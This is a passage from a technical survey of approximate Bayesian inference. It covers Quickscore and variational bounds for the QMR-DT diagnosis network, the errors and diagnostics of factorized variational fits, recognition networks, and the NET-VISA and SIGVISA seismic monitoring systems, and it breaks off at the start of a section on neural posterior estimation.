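In the model each disease is present or absent independently of the others, and a patient may have several at once. Arrows run from each disease to the findings it can cause. According to published statistics given in *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks* (Morris, 2001), a disease has about 70 such findings on average, and its probability before any findings are observed is between 0.00002 and 0.02.

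A rule called noisy-OR sets the probability of a finding. Each disease that is present has its own independent chance of causing the finding, and the finding is absent only if none of them causes it. Suppose disease A causes fever with probability 0.8 and disease B with probability 0.5. If a patient has both, the probability of no fever is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of fever is 0.9. A small "leak" probability covers causes outside the model. With this rule, a finding with 100 possible causes needs only 101 numbers instead of a full table with 2^100 rows.

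### Quickscore and the cost of positive findings

Suppose A has a prior probability of 0.01 and B of 0.02, and ignore the leak. The probability that a patient has no fever is a sum over four combinations of diseases. Both the priors and the noisy-OR rule multiply across diseases, so the sum splits into one bracket for each disease:

P(no fever) = (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2) × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.982

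For 600 diseases, this means 600 brackets instead of 2^600 terms. Each further negative finding only multiplies another number into the brackets, which adds little work and leaves the diseases independent of one another.

Positive findings are harder. The probability of a fever is 1 minus the product above, which is not itself a product over diseases. A fever also makes the diseases depend on each other: if a doctor rules out A, then B becomes more probable. One can still calculate the probability of several positive findings by rewriting it in terms of negative ones:

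P(fever and cough) = 1 − P(no fever) − P(no cough) + P(no fever and no cough)

Each term on the right is a product of brackets, one for each disease, but the number of terms doubles with each positive finding, so m positive findings require 2^m terms. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 1989) turned this calculation into an algorithm called Quickscore, which needs about a million terms for 20 positive findings and about 10^12 for 40.

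Heckerman argued that this was good enough for many patients, because doctors usually observe far fewer positive findings than there are diseases. On a Macintosh II, the program typically handled nine positive findings in less than a minute. It needed 15 minutes or less for a quarter of the 400 cases in a test library.

A decade later, Jaakkola and Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, put the practical limit at roughly 20 positive findings. Their 48 cases came from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors discuss difficult diagnoses. The median case had 36 positive findings and the largest had 61, and they estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case. General exact methods that use only the network's connections would be even worse, because a typical case would require a table over about 150 variables. The later *Exploiting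 Evidence in Probabilistic Inference* describes an exact method that computes the probabilities of all 600 diseases at once, whereas Quickscore computes them one at a time.

### Replacing findings with bounds

Jaakkola and Jordan replaced the exact probability of a positive finding with an upper bound that splits into one factor for each disease. Each disease has a strength, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that it fails to cause the finding, and x is the total strength of the diseases that are present. The finding has probability 1 − e^(−x). Plotted against x, the logarithm of this probability is a curve that bends downwards, so any tangent line lies on or above it. The height of the line is a constant plus a separate contribution from each disease, and taking the exponential turns this sum into a product.

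The slope of the line is adjustable. This table shows the bounds on the probability of fever for two slopes:

| Diseases present | Prior probability | Exact probability of fever | Bound, slope 0.25 | Bound, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9702 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| B only | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| A only | 0.0098 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 3.70 |
| both | 0.0002 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.81 |
| average, weighted by the prior | | 0.018 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

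Some of the bounds exceed 1, but they are still valid upper bounds. The last row gives the evidence and its two upper bounds. A slope of about 2 gives nearly the lowest possible bound here, because most of the prior probability is on "neither", where the line has to be low.

The bounded model is easy to compute with. With a slope of 2, the bound is 0.148, multiplied by 25 if A is present and by 4 if B is present. The posterior probability of A is then 0.25 / (0.99 + 0.25), or about 0.20. The exact posterior is about 0.45, more than twice the approximation. Although the approximation comes from a bound on the evidence, it does not bound the posterior.

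To reduce such errors, the method uses exact probabilities for the findings whose bounds cause the most error. It first replaces the probability of every positive finding with a bound and chooses the slopes that make the resulting bound on the evidence as low as possible. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The method then restores the exact probability of one finding at a time and records how far the bound falls. The findings with the largest falls are handled exactly by Quickscore, which needs only 256 terms for 8 findings or 4,096 for 12. The others keep their bounds. Jaakkola and Jordan do not claim that this selection method is optimal, but it gave far tighter bounds than choosing at random.

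### Accuracy on the 48 cases

Only four cases had few enough positive findings for an exact answer. On a 433 MHz computer, Quickscore averaged 26.9 seconds for these, against 0.11 seconds for the variational method with 8 findings treated exactly and 0.85 seconds with 12. Jaakkola and Jordan measured accuracy mainly by how well the method ranked the diseases. With 8 findings treated exactly, a doctor who wanted the 20 most probable diseases would find them all among the first 23 on the approximate list. The bounds contributed much of this accuracy, since the doctor would have to read more than 50 entries if the method ignored the other findings instead of bounding them.

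The other 44 cases had no exact answers, so Jaakkola and Jordan tried to obtain reference answers by sampling. They used an improved form of likelihood weighting, which draws diseases from a proposal distribution and corrects them with importance weights. Two runs of 400,000 samples often disagreed. Many of the estimates of the evidence were also impossible, because they lay well outside the rigorous variational upper and lower bounds, which are constructed in similar ways. The bounds were valuable here because they exposed sampling failures that would not have been apparent from a single run.

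In 24 of the 48 cases, both runs gave estimates approximately within the bounds and agreed closely about the diseases. Jaakkola and Jordan tentatively used these runs as the reference. The 20 most probable diseases in the reference were all among the first 30 on the variational list, which took 0.29 seconds per case to compute. With a sampler that ran for 8.83 seconds, a doctor would have had to read 70 entries to find all 20.

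These results suggest that the variational method could be a fast and useful diagnostic aid, but they are weak evidence about the size of its errors. The comparison left out half of the cases because they had no reliable reference values, and the method may well do worst on those cases. A method can also rank diseases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. A doctor deciding whether to order a risky test needs to know whether a disease has a probability of 0.2 or 0.45, as well as its rank.

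The method can also produce guaranteed intervals for individual posteriors by combining upper and lower bounds on the probability of the findings with and without the disease. Across all 48 cases, the intervals were tight for about a third of the diseases and excluded almost nothing for nearly half. They took less than 10 seconds per case to compute. The hardness theorems rule out an efficient method that always gives useful intervals, but a doctor using this one would know which answers had a guarantee.

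Jaakkola and Jordan blamed many of the vacuous intervals on Quickscore, which loses numerical precision when there are many positive findings. It adds terms that alternate in sign and can be close to 1 in size, while the total may be tiny. A computer that stores about 16 significant digits cannot recover a total of 10^−20 from such terms, so Quickscore can give a badly wrong answer even though it is mathematically exact.

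### The error of a factorized fit

Most variational inference today instead fits a distribution q from a simple family to the posterior, as the first section described. In the simplest family, called factorized, all latent variables are independent. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, note that variational inference tends to be faster than MCMC but lacks MCMC's long-run guarantee. It can only find a distribution close to the posterior, and how close depends on the family.

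Two Gaussian variables show what goes wrong. Suppose the posterior gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Plotted on a plane, most of the probability lies along a narrow diagonal ridge. If q consists of two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variances s and t, its divergence from the posterior is

(s + t) / (2 × 0.19) − ½ log s − ½ log t + a constant

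where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives 1/0.19 = 1/s, so the best fit has s = 0.19, and likewise t = 0.19. The correct variance is 1.

The number 0.19 is the variance one variable would have if the other's exact value were known, so the fit understates the uncertainty. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.85, but under the true posterior the variable falls inside it only about 61 per cent of the time.

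The fit is too narrow because the divergence is an average under q. It penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but barely penalises it for missing places where the posterior has some. Two independent Gaussians with the correct variances would form a round distribution that extends far off the ridge, with a divergence of 3.43. The narrow fit stays on the ridge near its centre and has a divergence of 0.83.

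Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that swapping the two distributions in the divergence gets each variance right when a factorized Gaussian is fitted to a Gaussian posterior. But the swapped divergence requires an average under the posterior, which one cannot compute. Training a network on simulated latent values and data avoids this problem, because the simulated latent values are themselves samples from the posterior for the simulated data.

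Margossian and colleagues proved that, when the true variables are correlated, a factorized approximation can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty. These are the variance of each variable, its precision, and the generalized variance, which measures the spread of all the variables jointly. For Gaussians, a variable's precision is 1 divided by the variance that remains once the other variables are known. In the example, a fit with variances of 1 matches the variance of each variable but greatly overstates their joint spread, because its generalized variance is 1 while the posterior's is 0.19. Someone who needs only one of these measures can choose a divergence that preserves it.

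Variational fits are usually overconfident, but not always. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) fitted a standard model of a treatment tried at eight schools. The model has latent variables for the effect at each school and for how much the schools differ. The posterior for the amount of difference peaks at zero, where all schools have the same effect. The fit was centered away from this peak because its objective also increases with spread. It therefore overestimated how much the schools differ and reported too much uncertainty about all eight effects. This means a user cannot correct variational answers by widening every interval.

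### Diagnostics and error bounds

Variational inference maximises a lower bound on the evidence, but the value of this bound is a poor guide to the quality of the fit. The gap between the bound and the true evidence is unknown, so a low value may mean a bad fit or just improbable data.

Yao and colleagues proposed checking q by drawing samples from it and examining the largest importance weights. If q is too narrow, rare samples at its edges have enormous weights. Fitting a curve to the largest weights gives a number, k-hat, that describes how heavy their tail is. The approximation q is good when k-hat is below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. When k-hat is low, the same weights can also correct the estimates.

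For the two correlated Gaussians, k-hat approaches 0.9 as the number of samples grows, so the check would catch the error. It also caught a poor fit in a model for classifying leukaemia from 7,129 features of 72 samples. The variational fit took minutes, while MCMC took hours, but k-hat was 9.8, and the fit had missed one of the two peaks in the distribution of some variables.

The k-hat check can still fail to detect that a fit has missed an entire peak. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the posterior has 80 per cent of its probability around 0 and 20 per cent around 3, with nothing in between. A Gaussian fitted to one peak matches it perfectly, so every sample has the same weight and k-hat is 0. Starting the fit from several distant points may reveal the other peak. Their second check draws latent values from the prior, simulates data from them and tests whether the fits are biased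 on average. It can reveal a missing peak when k-hat does not, but like a calibration test it measures only average behaviour.

A low k-hat does not prove that the answers are accurate, so Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, looked for rigorous limits on the error. They first showed that even when the divergence is below 0.9, the means of the two distributions can differ by arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations. Even when it is below 0.12, the true variance can exceed the fitted one by any factor.

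Their solution bounds the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the fitted mean is wrong by at most ε. For the version they use, the same is true of each standard deviation. The distance is intractable, but they bound it using a lower and an upper bound on the evidence together with the spread of the fit.

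The bounds hold but can be very loose. For a rewritten version of the schools model, the error in the mean was 0.14, but the bound on it was 15. The natural scale of that problem is about 10, so the bound was almost useless even though the answer was good. In a small regression problem with an approximating family that allowed correlations, the error was 0.01 and the bound was 0.39, on a scale of about 0.9. A user could act on that bound, though it is still loose.

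For the same regression, a factorized fit had a k-hat of 0.34, which suggested a good fit, although it completely missed the correlation between the variables. The error bound was 8.4, correctly too large to suggest a good fit. In practice one has to estimate the bounds from samples of the fit, and Huggins and colleagues advise against trusting them when k-hat exceeds 0.7. This method can therefore also make a poor fit look good, because a peak that no sample reaches cannot raise the estimate.

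Ordinary users may get less protection than this research suggests. In *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026) tested three widely used packages on simple models with known answers. One model had a single Gaussian variable, so the approximating family contained the exact posterior and a perfect optimiser would find it. With PyMC's default settings, the standard deviation was still off by about 5 per cent after millions of iterations. Using more samples per step or a different optimiser removed the bias.

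In TensorFlow Probability, the user must specify that a quantity such as a variance can only be positive. Otherwise the optimisation may continue without an error message and return nonsense. Andersen and colleagues also found that some useful diagnostics were missing. These software failures add to any error caused by the choice of family. They chose simple models because for most others nobody knows the best possible fit, let alone the exact posterior.

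### Morris's recognition networks

The variational methods above solve a new optimisation problem for every patient. Morris instead trained a neural network once to map a patient's findings directly to disease probabilities, and called it a recognition network. This is an early example of amortized inference, which later researchers developed into the neural posteriors that scientists now use with simulators.

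QMR-DT and its test cases were not publicly available, so Morris built an artificial network of similar size and structure, with over 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. He also modelled which findings a doctor records. Doctors mostly report positive findings, so an unreported finding is probably negative. Quickscore ignores this evidence, so its answers are wrong for patients whose records have this bias, even though it is exact for the model it uses. In Morris's training data, half of the positive findings and all of the negative ones went unreported.

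Morris trained the neural network on patients simulated from this extended model. The network received a 1 for each reported positive finding and a 0 for everything else, and returned a probability for each disease. He trained one version with 1,000 hidden units and another with none, which is a logistic regression. Each stage of training used ten million simulated patients.

The test used eight sets of 1,000 simulated patients, each with five diseases. Patients had an average of about 100 positive findings when none were hidden, and Quickscore would need 2^100 terms to handle that many. Morris compared the networks with the variational method of Jaakkola and Jordan and with an importance sampler that drew 100,000 samples per patient. He varied the share of hidden findings to see what happened when the network's assumptions about reporting were wrong.

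Both networks performed very well on all but one of the test sets. The larger one outperformed every other method when the reporting matched its training data. The logistic regression did almost as well with a third as many parameters, and it is much easier to interpret because each weight links one finding to one disease. The comparison partly favoured the networks, because neither competitor took account of how doctors report findings. To reduce this advantage, Morris added four test sets with far more negative findings visible, though he called these sets extremely unrealistic.

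Because no exact posteriors were available, Morris had each method list its most probable combinations of diseases and scored each combination by its joint probability with the findings. The probability of the findings is the same for every combination, so these scores can show that one method's list is better than another's. They do not show how accurate the probabilities were, since they do not measure what share of the posterior a list covers or whether diseases to which the network gives a probability of 0.2 are present in a fifth of such patients.

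## Monitoring nuclear tests with NET-VISA and SIGVISA: search and sampling in a working system

Someone who monitors earthquakes and explosions doesn't know beforehand how many events a day's recordings contain, whereas every QMR-DT diagnosis involves the same 600 or so diseases. Russell and his colleagues built two Bayesian systems for this problem. NET-VISA searches for the most probable list of events, and has helped analysts watch for nuclear tests since 2018. SIGVISA, a research system, applies MCMC to the raw recordings.

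### The monitoring task

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Of the certified stations, 155 record ground motion, and the others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material.

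Software first scans each seismic station's recording and notes an "arrival" wherever the shaking suddenly becomes much stronger than its recent average. It measures the arrival's time, strength and direction, and its slowness, which indicates how far the wave has travelled. The next step is to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, and where and when that event happened.

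In *NET-VISA* (2013), Arora, Russell and Sudderth gave three reasons why this is difficult. Nobody knows exactly how fast waves travel through each part of the Earth, up to 90 per cent of arrivals are false, and the network records many thousands of arrivals a day. If each of just 100 arrivals could come from either of two events or from noise, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, ways to label them.

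Global Association, a program from the 1990s, groups arrivals with rules of thumb and then locates each group. It missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of the events it reported were spurious, so human analysts correct its list. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues count 1.27 million automatic events between June 1999 and May 2023, and 945,000 in the analysts' fuller bulletin, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*.

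### NET-VISA's model

NET-VISA explicitly models how events produce arrivals. In *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Arora calls it an open-universe probability model, meaning that the number of objects is unknown. In the model, events occur at random, on average 4.6 times an hour. They become ten times rarer with each increase of one in magnitude, and all depths down to 700 km are equally likely. The location prior puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on a map of past seismic activity and spreads the rest evenly over the globe, because someone could set off an explosion anywhere.

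An event can send out 14 kinds of wave, called phases, which follow different paths through the Earth. For each phase and station, the model estimates the probability of detection from the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The predicted arrival time is the standard travel time plus a random error, whose typical size the designers estimated from past data. Stations also produce false arrivals, each at its own rate. A strong arrival can set off further "coda" arrivals as the shaking dies away, and these account for up to half of the total.

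To decide whether a candidate event belongs in the list, NET-VISA scores it by dividing the probability of the explanation that includes it by the probability of the one that omits it and treats its arrivals as false or coda. The evidence term cancels, so the score takes little computation.

Suppose the prior contributes a factor of 0.001 to the score and three stations have recorded a possible arrival. Each station had a 0.6 chance of detecting such an event, and each arrival is 20 times as probable if it came from the event as if it were noise. Each station therefore multiplies the score by 0.6 × 20 = 12, which brings it to about 1.7, and the event stays in the list. If a fourth station had a 0.9 chance of detecting the event but recorded nothing, the score falls to 0.17 and the event is removed. Classical methods typically ignore this negative evidence.

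### The search

NET-VISA searches for the most probable list of events through a series of local changes. It works on a moving time window and begins by labelling every new arrival as false or coda.

A "birth" move then proposes events. It treats an arrival as the fastest kind of wave from an event at the surface and calculates where and when that event occurred. After trying this for every arrival and for several points around each location, it improves the best candidate and saves it if its score exceeds 1. It repeats the process with the remaining arrivals until no candidate scores above 1.

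The algorithm then alternates between two improvement steps. One assigns each arrival to the event and phase that best explain it. The other tries 100 random adjustments to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude and keeps the best. Finally, a "death" move deletes any event with a score below 1, and the window moves forward by 15 minutes.

The search is hill climbing, since nearly every change has to raise the probability. It can get stuck on a list that no small change improves, even when a very different list is far more probable. For example, if the search has mistaken one event for two, moving a single arrival between them may lower the probability, even though moving all of them would raise it. The variational method for QMR-DT gave bounds on the evidence, but NET-VISA's search gives no bound on how much more probable the best list might be.

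Arora and colleagues note that an MCMC method could use similar moves, but their search was faster and more accurate than the simple MCMC methods they tried. The search took about 4.5 days to process a week of data on one processor core. Six cores easily kept up with normal activity, but the aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan required 160.

### One best explanation instead of a posterior

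Even a perfect search would return only the most probable list. Arora and colleagues concede that this is "not fully Bayesian in spirit", but returning one list let them compare NET-VISA directly with the existing software.

Reporting only the most probable list of events can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the data suggest ten doubtful events, each independently real with probability 0.6. The most probable list includes all ten, but the chance that all are real is only 0.6^10, or about 0.006, and on average four are false. If each had probability 0.4 instead, the most probable list would include none of them and would miss four real events on average. A treaty inspector would want to know about a possible explosion with probability 0.4.

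The score also isn't a posterior probability, and its value depends on the units. Each event added to the list has continuous quantities such as depth, for which the model defines a probability density. Measuring depth in metres instead of kilometres divides that density, and therefore every score, by 1,000. An event that scored 50 would then score 0.05 on the same data, below the threshold of 1. A posterior probability doesn't depend on the units, because it is calculated by integrating the density over a range of depths. In practice, users can adjust the threshold until they are satisfied with the balance between missed and false events.

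One weak event in the ocean north-east of New Zealand shows how a best list can mislead about location. Only three stations had recorded it, and the posterior had several separate peaks. NET-VISA chose a peak 2 degrees away from the analysts' location, while Global Association's nearest event was 8 degrees away. The natural logarithm of the score was 16.0 for NET-VISA's version and 13.3 for the analysts', so NET-VISA's version scored about 15 times as high. If the analysts were right, the error came from the model or the data, and better search would not have corrected it. A higher score for the analysts' version would have shown that the search had failed. Engineers can make this check whenever they have a trusted answer, but not for events that nobody has found.

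### How many events each program missed

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data from March 2009 that they had not used to fit the model. They counted an event in the analysts' bulletin as found if they could pair it with a reported event within 5 degrees (about 550 km) and 50 seconds. The data centre then ran its own evaluation, which allowed gaps of up to 18 degrees and 120 seconds but required paired events to share at least two arrivals. This evaluation used only the analysts' stricter bulletin, whose events need support from at least three primary stations.

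| Test period | Events in analysts' bulletin | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA | Reduction in missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
| Three months from June 2012 | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 45% |
| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 35% |

The claim that NET-VISA misses about 60 per cent fewer events comes from the first row. The reductions in the other two rows are smaller partly because some events had too few automatic arrivals for either program to find them. Without those events, the reductions rise to 55 and 43 per cent. NET-VISA also had a slight advantage, because Global Association does not let the network's auxiliary stations start an event.

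The programs located events about equally well, with average errors of 97 km for NET-VISA and 99 km for Global Association in the first test. NET-VISA's gains were largest where data were scarce, such as when all the stations lay to one side of an event. It did slightly worse on very deep events, finding 17 of the 31 below 400 km, while Global Association found 20. These are too few events to be sure the difference is real. A plausible cause is the model's assumption that all depths are equally likely, which a seismologist can find by reading the model.

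An event counts as "missed" here if the analysts listed it and the program did not, but analysts overlook events too. Arora and colleagues therefore also checked both lists against bulletins from regional networks, which have many more sensors. The regional bulletin for the continental United States had 132 events that week. The analysts had found 3 per cent of them and NET-VISA 14 per cent, so some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms were real events.

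### From prototype to operations

The project began in 2009, after the CTBTO invited machine-learning researchers to look at its data processing. NET-VISA started producing an automatic bulletin at the data centre in July 2017, and all analysts have used it since January 2018. Global Association, the older program, remained in use. Analysts reviewed its list first and then looked at any extra events that NET-VISA had found.

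The improvement continued in routine use between July 2018 and July 2019, when NET-VISA's bulletin contained 86 per cent of the events that analysts eventually published, compared with 70 per cent for Global Association's. Slightly more than half of the events NET-VISA reported had no match in the published bulletin, so analysts still rejected many of them.

Developers have also extended the model to sound waves in water and air. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimate of Origin Error*, Arora, Arora and colleagues (2021) added an MCMC module that estimates a 90 per cent confidence ellipse for each event's location. In tests on events with known locations, these ellipses were more accurate than those from the centre's older method. NET-VISA now provides some of the uncertainty that a best list lacks, but the ellipses do not show whether events are missing from the list.

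*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version whose priors come from roughly five to ten years of data. The operational version had relearned many of its priors every week from the previous 60 days of data. The longer period should make the results more consistent. The paper still calls the inference algorithm "heuristic".

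In 2025, Working Group B, the body of member states that deals with verification, accepted a proposal for analysts to start their review from this version's bulletin instead of Global Association's. The CTBTO report, published in June 2026, records the decision but not a completed switch. Analysts also scan the recordings for events missing from the automatic list. Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana (2025) found in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that this scanning still makes the bulletins significantly more complete.

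### SIGVISA's model of the recordings

NET-VISA works from the detections reported by station software, not from the recorded ground motion. If a wave is too weak to trigger the software, NET-VISA treats it as a missed detection and cannot use any other information in the recording. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) removed the detection step by modelling the recordings directly. Waves from neighbouring events cross the same rock and leave very similar traces, so data from even a single station may be enough to identify a weak event that resembles an earlier one.

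SIGVISA models each arriving wave as an envelope multiplied by a rapidly varying signal, and then adds background noise. The envelope rises in a straight line and then decays. Its parameters are the arrival time, rise time, amplitude and two decay rates. Another 220 coefficients describe the first 20 seconds of the rapidly varying signal. Gaussian processes, which model unknown functions whose values tend to be similar at nearby points, link these coefficients to the event's location. In regions without past events, SIGVISA cannot predict the signal's fine detail, but it can still use the envelopes.

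A random walk over all these quantities would hardly move. Shifting an arrival by a fraction of a second changes nearly all the coefficients needed to fit the recording, so a proposal that shifts the time and keeps the old coefficients is almost always rejected. Moore and Russell avoided this by integrating the coefficients out exactly. Given the envelopes, the recording is a weighted sum of Gaussian coefficients plus Gaussian noise, so its probability has a closed form that Kalman filtering, a standard method, evaluates efficiently. The random walk then covers only the events, envelopes and noise settings.

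### Reversible-jump MCMC

The walk must also be able to change the number of events. Ordinary MCMC compares states with the same number of coordinates, but each new event adds a longitude, latitude, depth, time and magnitude, along with the envelopes of its waves. Reversible-jump MCMC pairs every birth move with a death move that would undo it. In the simplest case, the algorithm accepts a birth with probability equal to this ratio, or 1 if the ratio is larger:

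(joint density with the event / joint density without it) × (probability of proposing the death / density of proposing this birth)

The second factor corrects for how likely the algorithm is to propose each move. It also solves the problem of units, because a change of units scales the joint density and the proposal density by the same factor, which cancels.

SIGVISA has two moves that propose a new event. One divides the possible locations, depths, times and magnitudes into a grid and scores each cell by how well an event there would explain the arrivals not yet assigned to an event. This move can find events in places with no recorded history. The other proposes events near past ones whose recordings resemble the new data, which makes it good at finding weak repeats of earlier events. Other moves split one event into two, merge two into one, swap the labels of neighbouring arrivals, or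 delete an event and propose it again elsewhere.

The walk may also include arrivals without an event, so it can build an event piece by piece instead of proposing all of it at once. Designing these moves took detailed knowledge of seismology, which supports Russell's remark that most real applications need a special-purpose proposal. Later systems train neural networks to make the proposals.

The system was still slow with exact integration, so Moore and Russell also made approximations. They treated the fine details of different new events as independent of each other given the training data, and fitted separate models to separate regions. They also split the two-week test period into 168 two-hour blocks and ran each block independently. With five chains per block, they used 840 cores for 48 hours. That is about 120 core-hours per hour of data from one part of the world, whereas NET-VISA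 had needed less than one core-hour per hour of data from the whole globe.

### Results in the western United States

The test period began 12 hours after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Wells, Nevada, in February 2008. Moore and Russell compared each system's output with a reference list from regional networks and temporary instruments, which included many sensors that SIGVISA could not use. They counted two events as a match if they were within 2 degrees and 50 seconds of each other.

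| Bulletin | Share of reference events found | Share of reported events matching the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Global Association | 6.4% | 51% |
| NET-VISA | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Human analysts | 9% | nearly all |
| SIGVISA | 19.3% | 51% |
| SIGVISA, most sensitive setting | 33% | 14% |

At the same rate of false alarms, SIGVISA found three times as many events as Global Association. It reduced the mean location error by a factor of four. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real events, including a likely mine explosion in Wyoming whose recorded signal closely matches the model's prediction.

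The test suited SIGVISA because almost all the natural events in the western US in those two weeks were repeats of earlier ones. The training data also included the first six hours of the Wells aftershocks. A nuclear test might take place where nothing has happened before, so Moore and Russell also looked at 24 events more than 50 km from any past event. At equal precision, SIGVISA and Global Association each found six of these, so SIGVISA's gain in sensitivity neither helped nor hurt its detection of events in new places. It did better only at its most sensitive setting, where it found six real events that all the other bulletins based on the treaty network had missed, along with many more false ones.

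### How MCMC goes wrong

An MCMC walk shorter than its mixing time still depends on where it started. Even in a longer walk, successive samples are correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. If the correlation is 0.99 between successive samples and decays geometrically over longer gaps, 10,000 steps estimate a mean about as precisely as 50 independent samples. The typical error is then about 0.14 posterior standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for 10,000 independent samples.

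Separated peaks, or modes, do more harm because the samples can look healthy. Suppose a weak event could have happened at site A or site B, with posterior probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and that locations between the two fit the data badly. A walk at A has a probability of 10^−6 per step of leaving for B. The probability that it is still at A after 10,000 steps is

(1 − 10^−6)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

If four independent chains all start at A, the probability that all four stay there is 0.99^4, or about 0.96. Their samples then put all the probability on A, although B is more than twice as probable.

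The usual diagnostic compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. It would not detect the problem here, because the chains agree. Starting two of the four chains at B would reveal the problem, but only someone who already suspected B would know to do that. Even then, averaging the chains would not give the right probabilities. Each site would get 0.5 simply because half the chains started there.

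A long enough run does solve the problem. In the long run the walk must cross from A to B as often as it crosses back, so it leaves B with probability 0.3/0.7 × 10^−6, or about 4.3 × 10^−7 per step. A chain of 100 million steps makes about 30 round trips and estimates the probability of A as 0.3, typically to within about 0.05. A better proposal needs far fewer steps. If a special move took the walk from A to B once in a thousand steps, 100,000 steps would give the same accuracy. SIGVISA's moves that delete an event and propose it again elsewhere serve this purpose, but they help only with locations that the proposals are reasonably likely to generate.

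Moore and Russell report neither mixing times nor convergence diagnostics. Comparing their five chains would not have been a standard convergence check, because three used one frequency band and two used another, so they had different posteriors. To produce the final list, Moore and Russell repeatedly took the highest-scoring event from any chain and left out duplicates. An event can enter this list even if only one chain found it, which makes the system less likely to overlook events but means that the merged list is no longer a sample from a posterior. Moore and Russell name the system's ability to quantify uncertainty as a subject for further work.

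### How far the model provides assurance

People could read the model, which helped them improve these systems. A statistician at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed the inputs to NET-VISA's detection probabilities, seismologists explained the physics, and CTBTO staff later worked on new priors without having to replace the rest of the system.

The model's separate terms also made it possible to address the safety worry that a prior based on past earthquakes might hide a nuclear test at a quiet site. Far from any past event, the model's density is 1,000 times lower than a uniform density over the globe, which lowers an event's log score by 6.9. In the New Zealand example, each matched arrival added between 8.8 and 14.8, so a single good arrival can outweigh the penalty. For North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, the location term was −12.7 in a total of about 820. It would be much harder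 to settle this question by examining a neural network's weights.

The model was much less useful for showing that the computed answers were right. No theorem bounds how many probable events the search overlooks, and convergence tests cannot guarantee that SIGVISA's samples are representative, for the reasons given in the section on hardness. The CTBTO came to trust NET-VISA by comparing its results with those of human analysts and outside bulletins over years, and it could have tested an opaque neural network in the same way.

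Such comparisons provide little direct evidence about nuclear tests, because nearly all the events are earthquakes. They will also become less independent if analysts start from NET-VISA's list, because analysts will then be more likely to miss events that the list omits. The new long-term priors also come from past data, so the model may learn from bulletins it helped to shape. The data centre can reduce this risk by continuing to scan recordings separately and to check its results against regional networks.

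## Tests of neural posteriors in simulation-based inference

Morris trained his network on patients simulated from a disease model. Scientists now train networks on simulated epidemics, particle collisions and merging black holes, an approach called simulation-based inference. A simulator is a program that takes parameters, such as an infection rate, makes many random choices and outputs artificial data. The parameters are the latent variables that the scientist wants to infer.

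It is usually impractical to calculate a simulator's joint density, because the same output can arise from an enormous number of sequences of random choices, and one would have to add up the probabilities of them all. This rules out ordinary MCMC and importance weights, but one can still run the program forwards. Researchers in simulation-based inference have tested neural posteriors on a large scale, which gives some evidence on whether people can measure the error of an inference routine they don't understand.

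### Training a network to output a posterior

The most direct method, neural posterior estimation, is amortized inference applied to a simulator. Researchers draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, and train a network q to maximize the average of log q(parameters | data) over many such pairs.

The network has to output a whole distribution. Many systems use a normalizing flow, which reshapes a Gaussian through a series of invertible steps that depend on the data. Users can draw samples from the result and calculate its density at any point.

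Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, give a short derivation of why the exact posterior has the best average score. Write p for the exact posterior. Then, over the simulated pairs,

average of log q = average of log p − average divergence between p and q

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p. The network therefore gets the best possible score only if it returns the exact posterior for every data set the simulator can produce.

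In the alarm model, the exact probability of a burglary after an alarm is about 0.183. A network that outputs 0.183 has an average score of −0.475 on simulated alarms. One that outputs 0.05 scores −0.589, and one that outputs 0.5 scores −0.693.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes neural ratio estimation, which instead trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of parameters and data from shuffled pairs. A burglary and an alarm occur together about 61 times as often in real pairs as in shuffled ones. A perfect classifier's output gives this ratio, and multiplying the ratio by the prior probability of 0.003 gives the posterior probability of 0.183 again. The method provides only a density, so drawing samples still requires MCMC.

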